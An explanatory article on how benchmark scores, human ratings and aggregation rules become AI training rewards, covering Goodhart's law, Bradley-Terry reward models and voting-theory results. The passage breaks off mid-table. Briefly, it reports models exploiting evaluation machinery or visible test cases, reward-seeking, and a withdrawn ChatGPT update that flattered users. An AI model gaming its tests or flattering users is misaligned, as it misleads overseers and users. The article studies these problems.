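# How evaluation scores and aggregated ratings shape AI training objectives

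## How a measurement comes to change a model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers, which training adjusts. The companies that build these models constantly measure them by running mathematics and coding tests, paying people to rate answers, counting users' thumbs-up clicks and tracking the figures on dashboards. They then use the same figures to decide what the next round of training should reward, which version to keep and whether to release it, so a flaw in the measurement can become a flaw in the model.

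### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers split a collection of web pages, books and code into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training procedure then computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The procedure uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step that way. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

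Developers call everything after this post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that flattered users and was withdrawn within days, describes the usual order. Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The base model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models, typically with the same prediction loss as before. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, a grader rates them, and the procedure changes the weights to make responses like the well-rated ones more probable.

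In this last stage researchers call the model a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The grader's number, R(x, y), is the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over the responses it produces. Suppose a policy gives a blunt answer with probability 0.6 and a friendly one with probability 0.4, and the grader gives the blunt answer 0.2 and the friendly one 0.9. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the average rises to 0.83. The friendly answer's correctness affects this average only if the grader checked it.

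In practice, training combines several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' liking and agreement with its Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and notes that the relative importance given to these signals shapes the final behaviour. Some of the signals come from a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings, because people cannot rate every response generated in training. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints.

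### Four routes from a score to the weights

An evaluation runs a checkpoint on a set of tasks and returns a score. It reads the weights and writes nothing to them, so a checkpoint that has answered ten thousand examination questions is bit for bit the same file as before. A score changes a model only when a program or a person acts on it. The same set of coding problems is an evaluation when a team puts the pass rate in a report, and a reward when a training program computes an update from it. (Test questions can also leak into the text used for pre-training, which researchers call contamination. In that case the questions change the model through ordinary prediction, and the score has no part in it.)

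A measurement changes a model most directly when its score is used as the reward in training. A program adjusts the model's weights after each batch of graded responses, usually without a person checking the scores.

A team can also use scores to choose between models. It may train several versions with different data or settings, score them all and keep the best, or save twenty checkpoints from one run and continue from the one that scores highest. The score isn't used to update the weights, but it determines which weights the team keeps. OpenAI describes a similar process in which its staff often test many small changes to training separately and then combine them in one candidate model.

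Before launch, the score becomes a release condition. At the time of its post-mortem, OpenAI had some evaluations that could block a launch, mostly those covering direct harm by malicious users. It used others, such as those for hallucination and deception, more to track progress. A candidate that passed went into an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and the company compared thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A candidate that fails a release condition generally goes back for more work, so even a pass-or-fail threshold can shape a model.

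Last, scores can be published as a ranking. A leaderboard changes a model indirectly, when its developer sees a rival ranked higher and changes the rewards or selection criteria to catch up. This is slow, but it can push many companies to optimize for the same score at once.

The routes also differ in how strongly they optimize for the measurement. A release decision is a choice between two options, and checkpoint selection might involve choosing among a few dozen. Reinforcement learning searches a space of responses too large to list, and it does so throughout the run.

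### Three things that people call the objective

The claim that metrics change a model's objectives is ambiguous because "objective" has at least three senses. A company might, for instance, train a model to tutor schoolchildren in algebra and use the pupils' star ratings as the reward.

The training objective is the average star rating, which is written in the program, where anyone with access can read it. The intended goal is that pupils come to understand algebra, which the program doesn't state anywhere. The learned aim is whatever the finished model's behaviour tracks. It might be clear explanation, or it might equally be explanation that agrees with what the pupil already thinks, since pupils like to hear that they were right.

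When a pupil's working is correct, both possibilities lead to much the same answers and the same stars. They lead to different answers when the pupil has made a mistake, so a tester who wants to know what the model learned has to collect mistakes. A bad result can arise in two ways. The ratings may have favoured agreement with wrong working, in which case the training objective departed from the intended goal. Or the ratings may have favoured correction, but the model still agrees with kinds of mistakes that never came up in training, in which case the learned aim departed from both the training objective and the intended goal.

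"Metrics change objectives" therefore makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- About the training objective, it means that a team looked at a figure and edited the reward. This happens, and companies can document it: the update that OpenAI withdrew had an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.
- About the intended goal, it is a claim about people. Staff who have watched star ratings for a year may come to treat a higher rating as the purpose of the product. The place to look is what they decide when ratings rise and the pupils' examination results do not.
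- About the learned aim, it means that training on stars produced behaviour that tracks stars, or something that tended to accompany stars. The program's text cannot settle this. Tests of the model's behaviour can bear on it, and the extreme case, in which the model acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards (reward-seeking), takes particular care to establish.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem with targets came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation adopted money supply growth as an intermediate target. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the measures the banks had chosen. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018),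 a first-person account reposted unsigned on a central-banking blog and evidently written by the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, and it reached a wider public when he reprinted the paper as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. He said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The reposted account calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets, so the central bank is no longer counting what people spend.

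The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 discussion of examination performance that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, applies it to the metrics that universities use to judge scientists. Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and so loses the suggestion that the outcome depends on circumstances.

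*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy.

In **regressional Goodhart**, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In AI, the checkpoint that scores highest on a noisy test owes its score partly to ability and partly to luck.

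The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Let each candidate's score be M = G + E, where G is its true quality and E is measurement error, both normally distributed around 0 with variance 1 and independent of each other. The variances add, so M has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is on average about 2.51, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

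E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)) = M / 2

The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 1.8, so if the team retests it on new questions with independent error, it should expect a score of about 1.8, not 3.5.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Expected quality if G were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
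| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In this model, the score overstates true quality, but choosing by score still helps, and choosing from more candidates helps more. This benefit depends on the error being normally distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which describes how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak law, where further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong law, where it does harm.

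A crude variation on the example gives the flavour. Let one candidate in fifty, whatever its quality, contain something that fools the grader into adding 10 points. With ten candidates the winner's expected true quality is about 0.9. With a hundred, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one contains the trick, and the expected quality falls to about 0.6 while the score climbs. (With a thousand it recovers to about 1.3, because the selection then works among the twenty or so tricked candidates. A distribution with a long enough tail keeps supplying larger errors and allows no such recovery.)

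In the **extremal** case, the proxy tracked the goal in the ordinary range, but optimisation has moved outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this into two kinds. In the first, the proxy was too simple, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve that looked straight over the observed stretch. In the second, the world or the instrument behaves differently at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit. In AI, a reward model that learned from ordinary answers can give top scores to strange text that no human rater saw.

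In the **causal** case, the proxy and the goal were correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers are better and also longer, so a reward model may use length as a sign of quality. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. A school that drills general test-taking technique has the same problem, since two tests that used to identify the same students as able will now do so less often.

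In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, an AI developer might train on a public benchmark's questions to rank higher on its leaderboard.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models applicants who can alter their data, at a cost, to raise what a published formula, such as a credit score, predicts for them. If altering a feature by an amount a costs c·a²/2, and the formula gives that feature a weight β, the applicant's best choice is a = β/c, which inflates the prediction by β²/c. Applicants therefore manipulate the most heavily weighted features most. A statistician who knows the cost can subtract the inflation in advance and make her predictions accurate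 again, although everyone still pays to manipulate. Nobody has a comparable cost function for the ways a language model might raise its score.

The model itself may also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets this case aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and it cautions that its results might not hold for stronger ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by the testing organisation METR on leading models that exploited the evaluation machinery or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task. These cases occurred under particular conditions and do not by themselves establish that the models had goals opposed to the testers'.

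A commenter in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* finds the taxonomy's "adversarial" category too broad to be of much use and doubts that the original law was about the regressional kind. The second doubt is fair for the effects of the banks' new assets. But each central bank had also chosen, from several measures of money, the one with the best past record. This is a small best-of-n selection, so the chosen measure may have done worse later partly because its past record had benefited from luck.

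For language models, the harder problem is telling which mechanism is at work. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the four categories as possible analogues and ask for evidence of the mechanism itself, because any of them could produce a rising score with flat quality. Some checks are simple. Testing a checkpoint on new questions shows whether its high score was luck, and a team that suspects its reward model rewards length can pad some answers and have people judge whether they improved.

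## From many raters to one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, but the people whose ratings supply that number often disagree, so training requires a procedure for combining their ratings. Social choice theory, a branch of economics that mostly concerns elections, treats these procedures as voting rules. A team that trains a language model chooses a voting rule when it decides how to clean its data and which loss to fit, even if it never discusses voting rules.

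### How a rating becomes a label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes how a public dataset of human comparisons for training reward models was built. The prompts come from two sets of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT for the coding and multilingual parts and WildChat for the general and science parts. Each sample contains a prompt and two responses, which three to five annotators judge independently, following written guidelines. Annotators for every part except the general one must meet stricter requirements. Each annotator records which response is better and how strongly, or marks both as invalid, but can penalize only the faults they notice.

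Which response counts as better depends on the guidelines raters are given. In one part of a widely used Anthropic dataset, raters were told to prefer helpful and honest responses, and in another part to prefer responses that did not go along with harmful requests. Raters could favor clear directions for picking a lock under the first instruction and reject them under the second. Once a team merges the two parts, the reward model receives the prompt and the responses but no record of which instruction the rater followed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. The rater's identity is also hidden context, since most pipelines combine the ratings anonymously.

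For quality control, *HelpSteer3-Preference* then drops any sample that even one annotator marked as having no valid response. For each remaining sample, it keeps the three annotations that agree most, averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. Suppose five annotators score a pair on a scale where +3 strongly favours the first response and −3 strongly favours the second, and they give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The three closest scores are +2, +2 and +1. Their average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, and the training data leaves out the two scores that favoured the second response.

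Keeping only the three of five votes that agree most is sensible if the two dissenters misread the question. But agreement measured after this filtering is weak evidence about the raters. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would always choose the same one, so the three votes kept would always be unanimous.

Agreement before filtering is hard to read as well. The simplest measure is how often two raters give the same answer. Researchers often correct it for luck with Cohen's kappa:

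κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. If a population divides 60 to 40 on every question and each person answers consistently, two people picked at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the team shuffles the order of the responses, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.04. The team would probably conclude from this figure that its raters were careless. It could check by asking the same people the same questions again, because only careless raters would change their answers.

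The last step before training is to combine the ratings on each pair. A team can average scores, as above. It can take a majority vote and keep one label per pair. Or it can pool the ratings, which means entering each rater's choice as its own training example. If 100 people split 60 to 40 between answers A and B, a majority vote yields a single example in which A wins, while pooling yields 60 examples in which A wins and 40 in which B does. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, many prominent systems use the majority vote and treat the dissent as noise. (Rewards built from users' thumbs-up clicks skip the guidelines and the repeated ratings altogether.)

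### What the reward model fits

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each response gets a score r, and the gap between two scores sets the probability that a rater prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. To build the reward model, a team can take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Training then minimises the following loss, summed over all the comparisons:

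loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Each update raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest when the model had scored the rejected response higher.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that, for a single pair, the loss is lowest when r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who chose A. For a 60–40 split, the best gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The average loss at that gap is 0.673, compared with 0.693 at a gap of 0 and 0.93 at an overconfident gap of 2.

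If the team takes a majority vote first, a 60–40 split becomes p = 1, and the formula has no finite answer. Training then keeps widening the gap until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large scores or the end of the run.

When all the ratings come from one person whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted gap estimates how much better A is than B for that person, relative to the noise in their choices. The gap is harder to interpret with many raters, because a 60 per cent share for A gives 0.41 whether everybody slightly prefers A or 60 per cent of people would always choose A and the rest never would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, who best explains the pooled comparisons and need not resemble anyone who made them.

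Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the gap. In the standard theory, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(s × r), where r is the response's reward and s is how hard training pushes towards reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two responses that start at 50 per cent each and differ in reward by 0.41 end up at 60 and 40 per cent if s is 1, and at 98 and 2 per cent if s is 10.

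### Sixty per cent against forty

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters would each gain 0.2 from getting answer A instead of answer B, and the other 40 per cent would each lose 2. The average benefit of A over B is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.68. A developer who wants to do the most good on average should train the model to give B.

If each rater votes for the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 to 40. The fitted gap is +0.41, and training pushes the model towards A.

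Real raters are less consistent, and the Bradley–Terry formula can describe this if each person's gain or loss replaces the reward gap. Someone who gains 0.2 from A picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 0.55. Someone who loses 2 picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^2), or 0.12. The share of votes for A is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.38. Because A gets a minority of the votes, the fitted gap is negative, at −0.50, and training pushes the model towards B.

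The inconsistency helps here because people who care less are less consistent. The majority barely mind which answer they get, so their votes are nearly random and largely cancel out, while almost all of the minority vote the same way. But this works only over a certain range of β, which measures how sharply raters respond to a difference between answers. A person who gains u from A picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βu)), and the calculation above has β = 1.

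| β | Share of votes for A | Fitted gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.3% | −0.07 |
| 1 | 37.8% | −0.50 |
| 4 | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| 10 | 52.8% | +0.11 |
| Always votes for the better answer | 60% | +0.41 |

The average benefit of A is −0.68 in every row. When β is small, A's share is close to 0.5 + β/4 × (average benefit), so the vote and the average both go against A. As β grows, the curve flattens. The minority already votes against A nearly every time, so its opposition can barely increase, while the majority, which slightly prefers A, votes for it more and more consistently. A takes the lead once β passes about 8.

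A developer who sees only the vote share can't tell which row applies. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help, because they don't show how much each person gains or loses. The clearest example is an even split, which could come from a population that is indifferent or from two equal camps that each find the other's answer intolerable. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these two cases.

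### Pooled ratings rank answers by Borda count

With more than two possible answers, the pooled Bradley–Terry fit matches a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count, in the version used here, is the average share of raters who prefer it to another answer from the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts if it has unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and can give every answer its own score.

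The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to any one answer's score can lower the loss further. Working out that condition for an answer y gives

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z))) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y, which increases with r_y. So an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

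For example, 60 per cent of raters might rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

A clear majority of raters rank A first, and A beats each rival head to head, yet B gets the highest reward. The fitted scores predict that B would beat A 58 per cent of the time, but B actually loses 60 to 40. B gets the highest reward because every rater ranks it first or second, whereas 40 per cent rank A last. B is arguably the better result because it is the compromise, but critics of Borda's rule say the rule tends to favour bland candidates over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. People often make the same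 complaint about chatbots.

If the team had first taken a majority vote on each pair, a step that looks like data cleaning, A would have won and the model would have learned to give that answer instead. Halpern and colleagues point out that voting before fitting turns the procedure into another classical rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none.

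In the table, the minority avoids its worst outcome because the pool happens to contain a compromise. Minorities don't always do this well. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Asked whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students, most say they would rather see something else. If 80 per cent of users always vote for the alternative and the rest always vote for the grant information, the grant information's reward is 1.39 lower. The majority gets slightly more relevant answers, but some of the other users may never learn how they could afford college. With only two answers to compare, Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so it doesn't protect the minority.

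Reward models share other well-known weaknesses of Borda's rule. One is that the ranking of two answers depends on what else is in the pool. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B. Adding near-copies can also change the ranking, and language models produce many of them because they often give one answer in several wordings. Suppose the pool also contains three paraphrases of A, and raters are indifferent between a paraphrase and the original. A's Borda count is now 0.54 and B's is 0.52, so A ranks first although no rater has changed their mind. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. This provably fixes the problem, but someone has to specify how similar two answers must be to count as close.

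Raters can also gain by lying. In the three-answer example, the 60 per cent who prefer A could claim to like C better than B. B's count would drop to 0.40, C's would rise to 0.50 and A would win with 0.60. Paid raters who never see the resulting model have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proposed defence, the Median-of-MLEs, which leaves raters little to gain from lying.

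Finally, the theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights. Luise Ge and colleagues prove that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, there are cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another but the fitted reward ranks it lower. This can happen because the weights that fit most of the comparisons may be wrong for that pair. The proof does not establish how often this happens in deployed systems.

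### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz and colleagues put a number on the damage. They suppose that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and votes by the Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness β. The distortion of a training method is the following ratio in the worst case over all populations of users, with unlimited comparisons:

distortion = (best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained model)

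A distortion of 1 would be perfect. A distortion of 4 means that, for some population, the method delivers only a quarter of the achievable benefit.

When each user supplies one comparison, they show that no method whatever can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 once β is large. For reinforcement learning on a pooled reward model, with no limit on how far training may move the policy, they find a worst case of at least about β and at most on the order of β². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) tightens the upper figure for Borda's rule to exactly twice the unavoidable minimum, in a related model where voters rank the answers.

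| β | Chance that a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as users choose more reliably, for the same reason as in the 60–40 example. When a user's choices between two options are inconsistent, we can tell that the preference is weak. More reliable users are less inconsistent, so their choices tell us less about how strong their preferences are.

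In practice, developers also keep the policy close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues find that, under this constraint, the distortion of pooled reward models can grow exponentially with β in the worst case, which would be a serious problem for the standard method. If the two answers in each comparison are sampled in a correlated way, the distortion has no limit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, does no better in their analysis.

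Nika Haghtalab, an author of the original paper, also co-wrote the reply. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of answers that raters compared and the distribution of answers that the starting model gives. They measure it by B, an upper bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two distributions. If no answer is more than ten times as likely under one as under the other, B can be set at log 10, or about 2.3, and a thousandfold limit gives 6.9. For a version of the method that caps the reward, they find that in a representative setting the distortion grows in proportion to β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, the best possible up to a constant factor.

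The two results are compatible, but the reply changes what a developer should worry about. A team avoids the exponential case if it collects ratings on its own starting model's answers, but if it reuses a public dataset of other models' answers, it could have a large mismatch and not know it. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that diverse preferences alone don't usually make the method break down. That seems a fair reading of the theorems, but a "moderate" loss can still leave users with a fraction of the possible benefit in the worst case, and measurements are needed to show how close real users come to that.

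Comparisons can mislead even when people don't disagree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat the questions as voters and the model's problem-solving strategies as candidates. Suppose a model can't tell easy questions from hard ones, so it must use one style for all of them. On nine questions out of ten, double-checking makes the answer slightly tedious and lowers its value by 0.1. On the tenth, it prevents an error and raises the value by 5. A perfectly consistent judge prefers the answer without double-checking on nine questions out of ten, although double-checking is better on average by 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.41. They prove that for any method that learns from rankings alone, however plentiful and accurate, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the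 number of strategies. They suggest this is one reason human comparisons have improved reasoning less than automatic checks of correctness have.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

All of this assumes that raters want one answer to win. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a forced choice between two answers can hide that people accept both. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia in its present sense dates from 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined.

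They collected recurring topics from Malaysian forums and social media and used a language model to turn them into prompts on contested local subjects such as religion, language and labour. Three language models then answered each prompt. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged the answers to each prompt. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, rather than picking a favourite, and wrote a short justification. The final data covered 107 prompts and 963 judgments.

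On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two of the three answers won the approval of two or more participants. Choosing a single winner per prompt made the answers in position A look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C. Counting every answer with majority approval gave 79 for A, 80 for B and 73 for C. Some of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

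The 79 per cent figure can't by itself show that participants shared a view of which answers were good. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 65 per cent. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65 per cent chance of approval, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, because a majority required only two votes out of three. So the figure mostly reflects how readily people said yes. The numbers for individuals are stronger evidence. In 225 of 321 cases, one person accepted more than one answer to the same prompt, which a forced choice could not have recorded. The written justifications also give specific reasons. For instance, one participant group's favourite reply about a village proverb offered practical advice, while another reply with majority support explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

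In principle, a pooled reward model can handle a prompt with two equally good answers, because forced choices between them should split evenly and give equal rewards. But if raters happen to lean slightly towards one for its style, say 55 to 45, hard optimisation can leave the policy giving that answer almost every time. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that twenty participants are too few to establish how common such prompts are in Malaysia or anywhere else.

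### Other ways to combine ratings

A maximin objective trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the best-known version. In the 60–40 example, taking B as the zero point, A gives the two groups 0.2 and −2 while B gives both 0, so the rule selects B. It would also help the low-income students. But the rule doesn't account for group size, so it would reject an answer from which 99 per cent of people gained 2 and 1 per cent lost 0.1. Applying it also requires knowing or inferring who belongs to which group. And because comparisons show only how much better one answer is than another for a given group, they can't establish whether one group's 0 is as good as another's. Somebody has to choose the zero point before the worst-off group can be identified.

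Maximal lotteries drop the requirement that one answer should win. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that raters prefer its draws to those of any other lottery at least as often as not. If one answer beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. If no answer does because the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery splits the probability among several answers. For example, if a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and the lottery gives each answer a probability of one third.

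Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole policies by training a policy against opponents built from its own earlier versions. It achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee when users give one comparison each, and Gölz and colleagues show that it keeps this guarantee when training has to stay near the starting policy. But it still relies on votes, so when everyone votes consistently in the 60–40 example, A beats B and the lottery gives A every time, despite the harm to the minority. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers the population as a whole but not subgroups, and explores whether a model that knows something about each user could provide a guarantee for many overlapping groups at once. Near-copies of an answer can still disturb the lottery, and a user who asks the same question twice may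 get different answers.

A team that prefers majority rule can also change the loss. An and colleagues design smooth losses that imitate Copeland's rule and the related Kemeny rule, so that ordinary gradient training can use them. Their Copeland loss favours an answer that beats all others head to head, which the standard loss may not do. It needs an extra penalty to keep the scores finite, and it still lets irrelevant answers affect the ranking. The evidence for it so far comes from synthetic experiments.

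All these rules take anonymous votes as given, but a team can instead collect or keep more information. It helps to ask each rater for two comparisons and record that they came from the same person. If raters see the same pair twice, indifferent raters will contradict themselves half the time, while raters in two opposed camps will repeat their answers. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person provide enough information about the mix of raters to optimise any chosen measure of collective welfare. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that recording how long raters take can also help, bringing the distortion down to 1 in the limit, if its model of how people decide is right. In practice, raters might choose slowly just because the answers are long.

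The reward model can also preserve the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on the Anthropic data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, and it identified the responses on which the two instructions conflicted without needing labels. Scoring those responses cautiously made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The same caution would presumably lower the score of a good answer to a question on which people simply disagree.

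*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits several reward models so that the share of models preferring response A over response B matches the share of raters who do. If raters split 60–40 in favor of A, three out of five models would prefer it. This requires at least two independent judgments on each response, which makes data collection more expensive. The method doesn't need to sort raters into groups, but the developer still has to decide how to use several reward models. The developer can show users more than one answer, pick one at random, or match each user to the model closest to their preferences. Matching does the most to give people what they want and may need only a handful of ratings per user, but it could also leave them hearing mostly what they already believe.

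## When a test score is itself the reward

Human raters are slow, and a person comparing two long proofs may prefer the wrong one. When a program can check the work, developers can use the result as the reward instead of human ratings. They then don't have to combine conflicting opinions, but the model learns from whatever the check measures and from any mistakes the check makes.

### Tests, rubrics and judges

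The usual check for code is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The reward may be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or it may be the share of tests that pass. For mathematics, an answer checker finds the final answer in a response and compares it with a stored one, so it must treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. They also apply to agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. In τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, a program compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one a correct run would have produced.

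All of these check the outcome, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning earns full marks.

Much of what people ask for has no stored answer to compare a response against, so a team can write a rubric instead. For a question about a headache, the rubric might give 0.4 for naming the likely cause, 0.3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 0.3 for avoiding wrong doses. A grader, usually another language model, marks each item, and the reward is the sum, so a response that does everything except explain when to see a doctor gets 0.7. During training, the model will tend to learn to earn the easiest points first, and a stock sentence about seeing a doctor is easier to produce than a diagnosis.

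In the least structured setup, called LLM-as-a-judge, researchers give a language model the prompt and the response and ask it for a score, say from 0 to 100. Unlike the Bradley–Terry reward models in the previous section, a judge doesn't need training on human comparisons, so a team can set one up in an afternoon.

### One prompt through a group-based update

However the score arises, the training program has to turn it into a change of weights. A common method samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in 2024. Each response gets an advantage:

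advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt asks what year a small-town library opened, and the reference answer is 1931. Of the model's five responses, one gives 1931, three give other years, and one is "I don't know". The correct response scores 1 and the other four score 0, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4.

To follow the update by hand, pretend that these five are the only responses the model can give and that each starts with a probability of 20 per cent. The update multiplies each probability by exp(0.2 × advantage) and rescales them to sum to 1. (The 0.2 is a step size, and real steps are far smaller.)

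| Response | Score | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 1 | +2.0 | 20% | 29% |
| 1928 | 0 | −0.5 | 20% | 18% |
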